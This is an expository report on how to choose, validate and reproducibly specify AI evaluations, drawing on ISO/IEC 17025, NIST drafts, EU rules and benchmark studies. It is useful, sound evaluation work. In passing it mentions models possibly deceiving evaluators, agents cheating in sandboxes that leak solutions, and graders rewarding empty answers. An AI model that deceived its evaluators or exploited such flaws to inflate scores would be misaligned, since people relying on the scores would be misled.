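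Standard methods, such as those from a national standards body, need verification, in which the laboratory shows that its own staff and equipment can carry out the method properly. Validation is for methods that the laboratory developed itself, and for standard methods that it has modified or wants to use for something new. It requires evidence that the method suits its intended use. (In NIST's outline for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV, people verify and validate the AI system. In a laboratory, they verify and validate the method.)

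Suppose the shop hires a laboratory to evaluate its assistant. If the laboratory uses a public benchmark, it could verify the method by running the benchmark on a model with a well-established score and checking that it gets a similar score. The shop's own 200 questions would need validation, because nobody has yet shown that they measure what the shop cares about.

*7.2.2 Validation of Methods*, an online restatement of the clause, lists characteristics that a laboratory can assess when it validates a method. Besides repeatability and reproducibility, several have a fairly close counterpart in AI evaluation:

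| Characteristic | In a water laboratory | In the refund evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement range | The concentrations of lead that the instrument can measure | The levels of ability that the questions can tell apart; if every assistant scores 99%, the questions are too easy |
| Limit of detection | The smallest amount of lead that the instrument can distinguish from none | The smallest difference between two assistants that 200 questions can reveal |
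| Selectivity | The instrument responds to lead and ignores other metals | The grader responds to correct answers and ignores wrong ones that contain "30 days" |
| Bias | Readings are too high on a sample of known concentration | The grader is more lenient than experienced staff |
| Robustness | Results stay the same in a warm room | Scores stay similar when the questions have different punctuation |
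| Cross-sensitivity | Salt in the water changes the reading | A long, polite introduction changes the mark |

The grader that only looked for the right number of days would have failed on selectivity before the shop had reported a single score.

A laboratory that changes a validated method must find out what the change does, and validate the method again if the change matters. This rule is useful for AI evaluations, where a method can change without any action by the laboratory. If the grader is a commercial language model, for example, the method changes whenever the supplier updates the model. The laboratory would have to fix the model version in advance or regularly check the grader on answers that people have already marked.

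Clause 7.6 deals with measurement uncertainty, the doubt that remains about any measured result. According to *Understanding ISO/IEC 17025 Clauses 7.6 and 7.7*, by the accreditation body PJLA, laboratories have to identify and evaluate the main contributors to this uncertainty. For the refund assistant, these include the random choice of tokens, the choice of questions and the grader's mistakes. The size of the uncertainty affects which method is good enough. If the assistant gets 87% of 200 questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is nearly five percentage points, so the laboratory could not confirm that the assistant meets the shop's target of 85%. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 1,100 questions. Evaluating uncertainty is hard in other fields too. ILAC (2021), the international association of accreditation bodies, notes that it is less mature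 in some areas of testing than in others.

Other parts of the standard are harder to transfer. iTeh Standards' summary of *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* includes metrological traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons linking a laboratory's instruments to a recognised reference. A kitchen scale can be traced to the definition of the kilogram, but no reference assistant exists whose accuracy on refund questions everybody accepts. The nearest substitute is a set of answers with agreed marks, which can calibrate only the grader and cannot show that the shop chose the right questions.

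The summary also covers interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. Evaluators can do this with a model whose weights they can copy, but when a supplier hosts a commercial model, two laboratories may be measuring different versions without knowing it.

The biggest gap comes from the word "method", which in ISO/IEC 17025 can be read as a synonym for "measurement procedure", according to a note in *7.2.1 Selection and Verification of Methods*. The standard is therefore most useful to an evaluator who has already decided to test something, and gives little help to one choosing between a benchmark and customer interviews.

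### NIST's outline for a TEVV standard

NIST's July 2025 outline covers that earlier decision. NIST plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a complete proposal that a standards committee can start from. It would submit the draft to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI.

NIST declines to prescribe methods for two reasons. AI and the methods for evaluating it are changing too quickly to standardise technical details, and AI systems and people's reasons for evaluating them vary too much. For example, a buyer may want to know whether a product meets their needs, while an assessor checks whether it conforms to a standard. Another practical reason for caution is that NIST does not expect to maintain the document after handing it over, so any detailed method it recommended could go out of date in a text that only an international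 committee could amend.

NIST describes a sequence for choosing evaluation activities rather than a list of approved methods. An organisation first works out what it needs and consults stakeholders. It then turns those needs into objectives, and the objectives into requirements specific enough to check, before choosing evaluation activities. Constraints on technology, method, time, budget and skills narrow the options throughout the process.

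For example, the shop's objective might be to treat customers fairly. One requirement could be that two customers with identical claims get the same decision, whatever their names. The team could test this by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in the name. This would leave other questions of fairness open. NIST expects that evaluation methods may never fully settle some contested objectives, including some about ethical behaviour.

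Other objectives can be tested in theory but not in practice, because there are too many possible situations. If the shop has ten product categories, eight reasons for a return, five payment methods and four languages, there are 1,600 combinations, and its 200 questions can cover at most an eighth of them. NIST plans to provide guidance on using risk to set priorities in such cases. The shop could start with expensive products and with mistakes that customers would struggle to get corrected.

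The methods themselves would go into an appendix, which NIST describes as "a necessarily incomplete catalog". Each entry would have these fields:

- a description of the approach
- the inputs it requires and the outputs to expect
- situations in which it may apply
- its limitations, strengths and weaknesses in practice, such as contamination (test items that the model saw in training)
- the topics or questions it suits, possibly including the best stage in a system's life to use it
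- references
- pointers to related entries, such as a specific technique that fits within a broader approach.

An evaluator could use such a catalogue to rule out methods. For example, an evaluator without access to customers could skip every entry that lists customers as a required input. The catalogue would be less helpful for choosing between the remaining methods, because it has no separate field for cost or for how well another team can repeat the method. Authors could cover both under strengths and weaknesses, but they will often leave them out because they aren't required to include them.

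NIST also wants evaluators to explain in their reports why they made certain choices, such as prioritizing one objective over another. This gives readers reasons they can challenge. For example, an evaluator who used a benchmark because they couldn't afford a field test would have to say so.

NIST had published no full draft of the TEVV standard by July 30, 2026, when its project page still listed only the outline, and it seems not to have published one since. The project's first full draft instead covered the public documentation of AI models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, described staff as still working on concrete text. NIST plans further rounds of comment on its draft before submitting it to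 the international committee, which can then change it.

### The TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a more practical framework, AI 200-2. NIST calls it the TEVV-Athlon, apparently by analogy with a decathlon, since it combines several events into one assessment. An organisation tests its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes Blocks as the measurement domains the organisation targeted. The draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon and practical guidance on conducting one.

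The four stages have rather abstract names, which Marks (2026) lists in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. For the refund assistant, they might go as follows:

1. Articulate and organise. The manager writes down that she wants to close the evening chat without leaving customers worse off, and the team plans the evaluation around that objective.
2. Define and construct. The team picks its Blocks, perhaps correct use of the policy, successful refunds and resistance to fraud. It then designs Events to produce data on them. The 200 questions could serve the first Block, a field test the second and a red-team exercise the third. Its Tools might include a grader and a customer survey.
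3. Apply and measure. The team runs the Events and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. The team works out what the results mean together and whether they support closing the chat. If the assistant knows the policy but a forged receipt fools it, the manager might keep a member of staff to approve large refunds.

Evaluators choose the method in the second stage, after the objective is set and before collecting any data. A team that starts with a favourite benchmark would have to justify it against an objective that someone else has already written.

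Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, reports that NIST also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure can stop being good once people treat it as a target. If the assistant's supplier knows the shop's 200 questions, it can improve the score by fixing only those answers. NIST recommends combining complementary approaches and testing under real conditions. Disagreements between methods in NIST's own ARIA pilot support this advice.

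Marks expects pressure to turn the framework into a checklist, since auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. A firm could fill in all four stages and still learn little. He wants managers to ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they left untested. These are good questions for a manager who can get answers, but a customer who sees only a supplier's summary may not be able to ask them.

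Flexibility also makes results harder to compare. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts NIST's draft framework, under which organisations build their own evaluations, with one-size-fits-all tests. Two shops that buy the same assistant could build different evaluations and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. The comment period on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

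### When automated benchmarks fit

NIST's most detailed guidance on choosing a method, the AI 800-2 draft that CAISI released in January 2026, covers only automated benchmarks for language models and agents. Under two of its nine practices, evaluators should define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them. The draft also has a table that distinguishes evaluations suited to automated benchmarks from those that need other methods, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

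As the previous section described, the draft favours benchmarks for structured, verifiable and stable tasks. Smith adds that evaluators should record what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the thing directly or is only a proxy. For example, questions about the shop's refund policy directly measure an assistant's knowledge of that policy. A general reading test would be a proxy, and the shop would need some reason to believe that assistants that score well on it also get refund policies right.

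The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft in its own guidance. It tells evaluators to survey public benchmarks and then check each candidate. They should read some items where they can, ask whether the difficulty suits the models, look for contamination, and consider cost and whether others have published results. The Network also warns that deciding to automate grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score, so it wants them to treat automation as a separate design decision and compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

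The Princeton researchers think benchmarks can do more than the draft suggests. CAISI focuses on capability, meaning what a model can do, and the researchers would add reliability as an equal objective. In their sense, a reliable agent scores consistently, copes with reworded requests, recognises when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe errors. Their evidence is over 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy from early 2024 to late 2025. If they are right, an evaluator choosing a benchmark should check whether it allows repeated runs and deliberate variations.

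They also distinguish between AI that assists a person and AI that acts alone. An agent that is 90% accurate may be good enough for the first purpose but not for the second. If the shop closes its evening chat as planned, the assistant will go from assisting staff to acting alone. A score that was acceptable while staff could step in would then be too low, even though neither the assistant nor the benchmark had changed.

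Eighteen civil society organisations praised CAISI's effort to improve validity and reproducibility but asked for firmer requirements in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). EPIC (2026), one of the signatories, reports that the group wants civil rights principles to be explicit requirements and supports benchmarks for particular domains, such as housing and lending. A general benchmark for a lending assistant might never test whether it treats two applicants equally, so an evaluator could follow the selection practices carefully and still miss discrimination.

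AI 800-2 apparently remains a draft. Comments closed on March 31, 2026, the Network was still citing the initial public draft in July, and there is no sign of a final version since. (NIST deals with the statistics of benchmark scores in a separate publication, AI 800-3.)

### The EU's code of practice and the ISO testing series

The European Union has gone further for the most powerful models. Its AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that providers can demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission's powers to enforce the obligations began on August 2, 2026.

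The code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, which include help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a flaw in the set-up. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had earlier proposed these three qualities, along with portability, for evaluations in the EU.

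Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Providers must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the chance of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the effort must match both the model's expected use and the abilities of the people who might misuse it. A quick set of questions would not be enough if a skilled attacker would give the model extra tools and hours of computing time. Suitable measures include changing the scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model (training it further).

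Elicitation makes reproducibility harder. If an evaluator spends two weeks improving the prompts for one model, another team can repeat the procedure only if the evaluator records every prompt. The code requires both elicitation and reproducibility, so in practice a provider needs a detailed record of how it arrived at its final set-up.

Appendix 3.5 requires providers to have independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions: one for a provider that can show its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and one for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a good deal while few organisations have the necessary skills.

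ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code also requires providers to gather information that does not depend on the particular model, in addition to evaluating the model itself. A benchmark score alone therefore cannot determine risk.

Because the code uses the phrase "state of the art", its requirements can change as new methods appear, without an amendment. But a provider can't be sure in advance that the Commission will agree with it about what currently counts as state of the art.

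SC 42, the subcommittee that NIST hopes will take up its draft, already has a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. In 2025, ISO and IEC published Part 2, an overview, as a technical specification, a type of document they use when a subject is still developing. Parts on red teaming and on verification and validation were in preparation at that time. NIST intends its framework to be higher-level than these documents and to help people apply them.

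### Should a standard prescribe methods?

NIST invited comments on its TEVV outline until September 12, 2025. Several groups welcomed the decision to offer a framework but asked for things a pure framework would leave out, so the dispute is mostly about which exceptions to make.

The main argument for a framework is that prescribed methods go out of date. More than a year after NIST published its outline, there was still no full draft, and models had changed greatly. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, praises NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a fast-moving field. It also cites analyses in which AI systems could look up about 3% of benchmark questions in public sources, and performance fell by 15% when researchers removed this leakage. The 15% fall presumably applies to the affected questions, because 3% of the questions cannot move an overall score by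 more than three percentage points. A standard that named those benchmarks would still have required people to use tests with this flaw.

A standard can be strict without naming any test. ISO/IEC 17025 requires evidence that a method works, and that requirement still applies after a particular method becomes obsolete. Hugging Face similarly asks NIST for more detail on validity and reliability, including accepted thresholds, confidence intervals and measures of agreement between annotators. Confidence intervals are easy to require because almost any numerical evaluation can report them. Universal thresholds are harder to justify, since 85% agreement between two annotators may be good enough for a film recommender but not for a system that reads X-rays. A standard could instead require each evaluator to set a threshold in advance, based on the decision at stake.

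The case for prescribing a method is that organisations free to choose can pick whichever one gives them the best result. Suppose a supplier can choose among five reasonable metrics, and an inadequate assistant has a 20% chance of passing on each. If the metrics are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a supplier that tries all five and reports the best one still has a big advantage, and following a framework would not stop it from doing this.

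TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, worries instead that organisations often default to simple metrics such as accuracy. It proposes a standard library of mathematically defined metrics for each kind of risk, from which organisations would choose according to their context. The library would help inexperienced evaluators and make terms like "robust" more precise. It would do little about the supplier with five metrics, who could still pick the most flattering one from the library. To prevent that, the standard would also have to require suppliers to commit to a metric before seeing any results, or to report every metric they tried.

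A defender of the framework could answer that compulsory tests also invite cheating, because suppliers can train for a test they know, as Goodhart's law predicts. This objection is serious for fixed public benchmarks but weaker for secret tests. NIST itself fixes the test in its programme with secret data. Participation is voluntary, and NIST has cautioned against overinterpreting early results from so few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Prescribing the test makes most sense for comparing models, because nobody can compare two models fairly if each developer picks its own test.

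TechNet comes closest to demanding a particular method. NIST had moved nearly all methods to an appendix, and TechNet wants red teaming in the main text as a core step for high-risk systems. It reasons that some evaluations confirm that a system meets its stated requirements, while others search for unknown flaws. A shop that only runs its 200 questions will learn nothing about forged receipts if no question mentions one, and it would have no reason to look further after a perfect score. This is a good argument for requiring some kind of adversarial search.

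NIST points out in the outline that people use "red teaming" for very different activities. If a standard required red teaming without defining it, two interns who spend an afternoon trying to trick the assistant could satisfy the requirement. TechNet accepts that the standard would have to define the practice and explain when and how to do it. The standard would probably also need to set minimums for the attackers' skills, time and access, which would differ between a refund assistant and a system that controls a power station.

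*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, argues for separate rules for different kinds of AI. The Forum gives the example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program accepts one kind of input and gives a narrow range of outputs, so people know fairly well what to test. Nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore wants a separate appendix with detailed guidance for these models, on matters such as modelling threats, involving experts in biology or cybersecurity, and measuring marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it.

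Asking for the most detailed guidance where people know least about what to test is somewhat contradictory. The Forum could reply that its guidance would describe how to look for dangers rather than set a fixed list of them. A greater concern is that the Forum wants NIST to draw on the Forum's own technical reports, which reflect a consensus among its member firms. Those firms would be helping to write the rules for evaluating their own products. Their experience is still valuable, because few other organisations have run such evaluations, but the committee would need reviewers from outside the industry.

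The Forum also asks NIST to separate models from systems, since a deployed system usually has safeguards that the underlying model lacks. This distinction affects the choice of method, because a test of the model alone might show that it can be tricked into approving a false refund claim, even though the shop's software blocks every refund above £50. Whether to test the model or the whole system depends on what the evaluation is meant to show.

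The American College of Radiology (2025) focuses on terminology and takes no direct position on whether standards should prescribe methods. It points out that health regulators may say "validation" where NIST would say "evaluation". A hospital required to "validate" a system could reasonably choose the wrong method if it doesn't know which meaning applies. The College recommends a table that reconciles NIST's terms with those in an existing ISO vocabulary.

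It also finds NIST's treatment of evaluation after deployment inadequate. If a hospital replaces its scanners, a program that was accurate on the old images may do worse on the new ones, and no evaluation method used before deployment can rule this out. TechNet likewise wants continuous monitoring, with further testing when important metrics change. Defenders of a framework have no obvious reason to oppose a monitoring requirement, since it does not dictate how to monitor.

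The U.S. Chamber of Commerce defends voluntary standards because they leave room for rapid technological change. Voluntary standards can still be specific, though. ACM's badges and NIST's secret tests, for example, are voluntary but have definite conditions.

The case against requiring specific techniques is strong for most evaluations, except comparisons between products and evaluations of high-risk systems. The case against having any firm requirements is much weaker. Frameworks are most open to abuse when evaluators can choose a convenient method without breaking any rule.

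### What a usable selection rule would contain

The rule "choose an appropriate method" is unusable because an auditor could almost never show that someone had broken it. A better rule would require written evidence at each point where evaluators might otherwise simply do what they prefer.

A standard would first need a threshold for which uses justify the effort of evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which considers bodies that would check AI tools on behalf of others, recommends deciding first whether a particular use needs evaluation at all, and then whether it needs an outside evaluator. A company might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening may justify an independent check. Without such a threshold, a standard would burden harmless uses, and organisations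 would learn to treat the paperwork as a formality.

Above that threshold, the rule could require the following:

- A boundary. The evaluator states the claim, the version of the system, the users and the conditions, and any finding applies only within them.
- Conditions for each method. A benchmark might be acceptable on its own only if the task is structured, verifiable and stable, and the claim does not depend on how people behave. These conditions could go in an annex that the committee updates more often than the main text.
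- Evidence that the method works for this purpose. As in ISO/IEC 17025, a published method would need verification and a new one validation, with an estimate of uncertainty small enough for the decision. For interviews and other methods that are not measurements, the evaluator would need to justify the choice of participants and show how the conclusions follow from what they said.
- A dated record of the choice. Before collecting results, the evaluator writes down the method, the pass mark, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, including lack of money.
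- A search for unknown failures if the system is high-risk, with a stated minimum of time, skill and access.
- Events that reopen the choice, such as a new model version, a new group of users or a pattern of complaints.

The shop might try to save money by using only its 200 questions to support its second claim, that the assistant can settle refunds for evening customers as well as staff can. The auditor can reject this from the documents alone, because the claim depends on what customers do after they read the reply and so fails the condition for using a benchmark on its own. The shop could run the field test, or it could narrow the claim to the assistant's knowledge of the refund policy. The benchmark would be acceptable for the narrower claim, but the manager would no longer have the evidence she needs to close the evening chat.

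## Specifying an evaluation so that another team can run it

The online shop has chosen a benchmark to support its claim about the refund policy. So that the buyer's engineer can repeat the run, the shop's team has to fix and write down these settings, listed in the order in which a run uses them:

1. The item set, with its version and any items the team left out.
2. The model snapshot, meaning a dated version of the model rather than a name such as "latest".
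3. The provider that runs the model, and the numerical precision it uses.
4. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the chat template (the format that joins instructions and messages into one text for the model).
5. The sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
6. The reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.
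7. The scaffold and its tools.
8. The sandbox, including its memory, network access and time limits.
9. The safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and whether they were on.
10. The grader and its rubric, which is the written marking scheme.
11. The rule that turns trials into a score.

Scores still vary between runs even when all of these are fixed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a coding agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If the settings are also unknown, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from chance or from a changed setting.

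### The questions

Different teams may run different subsets of even a well-known item set. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the code and a description of the bug and tries to fix it, and a program then tests the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI used 477 of the items for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs benchmarks, uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. A model that solved all 484 and failed the other 16 would score 3.2 percentage points lower on the full set. Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller, and for GPT-5 Mini it was 0.1 points.

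Item sets also change over time. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, now number its versions by what users should do with old results. When the first number changes, users have to rerun the benchmark because the tasks or the environment have changed. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the stored outputs. When the third changes, they can keep their old scores. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so it required a rerun. If the shop rewords a question, it should raise the first number, but if it only corrects a reference answer, it can regrade the transcripts it already has.

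### The model and its provider

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so any company can serve the model. Some providers quantize the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits to save memory. This can change the model's answers.

A model's name doesn't show what a provider has done to the model, or even that the provider is serving that model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 96 endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) simple questions such as "Name a color" and compared the one-word answers with each model's usual ones. Ninety-two endpoints matched their advertised models. One was serving Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, one behaved like its advertised model with reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved. Eighteen of the 92 matching endpoints still answered measurably differently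 from other providers' endpoints for the same model.

To test how much the provider affects scores, Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and kept everything else constant. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and some set a lower maximum answer length than they advertised. Providers were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test models soon after release. The software interface can also affect scores. Epoch cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks.

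A team often can't find out the numerical precision at which a provider runs a model. The French government's platform for comparing chatbots tries to avoid heavily quantized models, but *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that some providers may use lower precision without disclosing it. The accurate entry in the run record is then "not disclosed". *DiFR* (2025) describes an external check that compares a provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model. Even at temperature zero, five providers of the same small Llama model diverged from the copy by substantially different amounts. However, a harmless difference in the chat template can also cause divergence, so this check cannot prove that a provider has degraded the model.

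### What reaches the model

Providers can also add text to the prompt. Parikh checked the bills for this, since customers normally pay for every input token. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with Grok 4.7, so either the provider or OpenRouter, the intermediary that handled the requests, had added more than 1,200 tokens that Parikh could not see. Four GPT-5 models gave the correct date although the bill showed no added text, while GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not give it.

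This could easily affect the refund assistant. A customer who bought a coat on 3 September and asks whether she can still return it will get a reliable answer only if the assistant knows the current date. If the shop's supplier moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, the assistant might start getting such questions wrong, and the team would probably blame the new model's reasoning. The team can avoid this by putting the current date in its own system prompt. It should also send the same short message before every run and record how many input tokens the provider bills for it, because a change in that number would suggest the hidden text had changed.

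The specification needs to give the version of the chat template separately from that of the weights, because two teams with identical weights could get different results if their templates differ. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the vLLM model-serving project, advises users of Kimi K2 to choose a copy whose template dates from after a particular update, because the model's tool use depends on the template.

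Sampling settings tend to differ because each evaluation library has its own defaults. Epoch AI compared four libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and several prompt wordings. When it varied both with one of OpenAI's open-weight models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied similarly with a single implementation, so the settings may have had no effect. Other models are more sensitive. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores reported by users and found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons.

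The team should record both the reasoning effort it requested and how much the model actually reasoned. Epoch found that the requested effort did not reach one provider, Amazon Bedrock, through OpenRouter, so a model performed the same at all three effort levels. In Parikh's audit, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 endpoints, on none at three and on 38% at one. Many providers report the number of reasoning tokens with each answer, so the team can easily check how much the model reasoned.

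### The scaffold

Epoch considers the scaffold the most influential part of the set-up for SWE-bench Verified. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The gap between scaffolds was sometimes larger for earlier models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models often failed to call Epoch's tools correctly, and each time they lost the item, whether or not they could have fixed the bug.

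In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the benchmark a new version number, re-evaluated key models and removed older results from the default graph. Without the version number, a reader could have mistaken the rise for progress in the models. Because Epoch made the three changes at once, the new scores don't show how much each one contributed to the rise.

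The refund assistant's scaffold might paste only the first 1,000 words of the policy page into the model's input. If the rule about sale items comes after that, the assistant will get those questions wrong however good the model is. An engineer who builds her own scaffold and pastes in the whole page would get a higher score from the same model. "The assistant looks up the policy" accurately describes both scaffolds, so the shop has to share the code or at least state the word limit.

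### The sandbox

Epoch rates the environment's effect as moderate compared with the scaffold's. The effect is usually small unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. To prevent cheating on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

Memory limits can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that used the same model, scaffold and tasks but six different resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allocation, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the overall score was six percentage points higher.

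The drop in errors explains only part of that gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes fell but the score didn't clearly change, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a solution. Beyond that, scores rose faster than errors fell, and agents could install large software packages that had previously exhausted the memory. Generous limits therefore reward a different way of working, so the name "Terminal-Bench 2.0" doesn't fully identify the test unless the limits are also stated. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

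Anthropic recommends stating two numbers for each task: the resources it is guaranteed and the resource use at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses this method to set its resources and gives agents eight hours for each task. Frontier models now rarely, if ever, run out of time.

A sandbox also has to start from the same state every time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise benchmark developers to clear leftover data between tasks, freeze the environment on release and avoid websites that change. If the assistant refunds an invented customer and nobody resets the database, in the next run it will correctly find that she has already been refunded, and the grader will mark it wrong for not paying her. The software inside the sandbox has to stay the same too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench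 Verified* notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version.

### Safeguards, grading and scoring

Safeguards can lower a model's score even when the model is able to do the task. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, refusals account for a large share of the remaining errors, and the maintainers removed two tasks because of them. If the shop's questions include one from a customer whose card was stolen, a fraud filter could block it. The filter should stay on when the claim is about what customers will experience, but not necessarily when it is about what the model can answer.

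Automatic graders can pass bad work, as the day-counting grader did. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in tau-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The empty agent scored this well because some customers ask for changes that the rules forbid, and the grader then counts doing nothing as correct. If the run record gives the grader's exact rules, other people can spot such a flaw before they trust the score.

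The last setting, the rule that turns trials into a score, can have the largest effect. Suppose the team runs three trials per question, and the assistant has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time. The same 600 transcripts would then give a score of about 70% if the score is the average over all trials, 78% if a question counts as correct when most of its trials are right, 97% if one right answer is enough, and 34% if all three must be right.

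The rule also has to cover trials that fail for technical reasons. If ten of the shop's 200 requests time out and the assistant answers 140 of the others correctly, it scores 70% if timeouts count as wrong and 74% if the team excludes them. In its comparison of providers, Epoch counted such failures as wrong after up to three retries. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it normally makes sure no errors remain.

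### The International Network's guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice on how to run an evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes an earlier stage of this work, a list of practices and open questions that followed a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

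The Network wants evaluators to keep the data they use to improve the set-up separate from the data they use for the final score. It suggests three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of about two to five items, which evaluators read by hand to see how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they don't look at until the tuning is finished.

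Suppose the shop's team tries ten equally good prompts on all 200 questions and reports the best score. If the assistant's true accuracy is 70% with every prompt, the best of ten independent scores would average about 75%. The team's scores would be correlated because every prompt is tested on the same questions, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still come from chance rather than a better prompt.

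The suggested percentages would suit the shop badly because they would leave about 50 of its 200 questions for the final score. The margin of error on a score of 70% would then grow from about six percentage points to about 13. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The shop could write 45 extra questions, use five to explore and 40 to tune, and keep the original 200 for the final run.

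The Network recommends numbering versions of the evaluation's code so that the last digit changes with bug fixes. Terminal-Bench's numbering is more useful here, because fixing a grader bug can change every score, and users need to know whether to regrade. The Network also advises starting with small runs on part of the data, which can reveal missing logs or a broken prompt before the team pays for a full run.

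The guidance warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of quantization, software bugs or a faulty chat template. To detect this, evaluators should run the exploratory set and compare the results with published scores. But an exploratory set of two to five items is large enough to reveal empty answers, not a ten-point drop in the score. The shop's own questions also have no published scores, so its team would do better to run a public benchmark through the same endpoint and compare that result with the published one.

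Moonshot AI offers such a check for its Kimi models, with six tests that each target particular faults. One requires very long answers, because the effects of quantization may not show in short ones. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Parikh's method is much cheaper. It identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using forty one-word answers, and the whole audit cost $7.20. It is good at catching a substituted model but may miss a slightly degraded copy, which may still resemble the original more than it resembles any other model.

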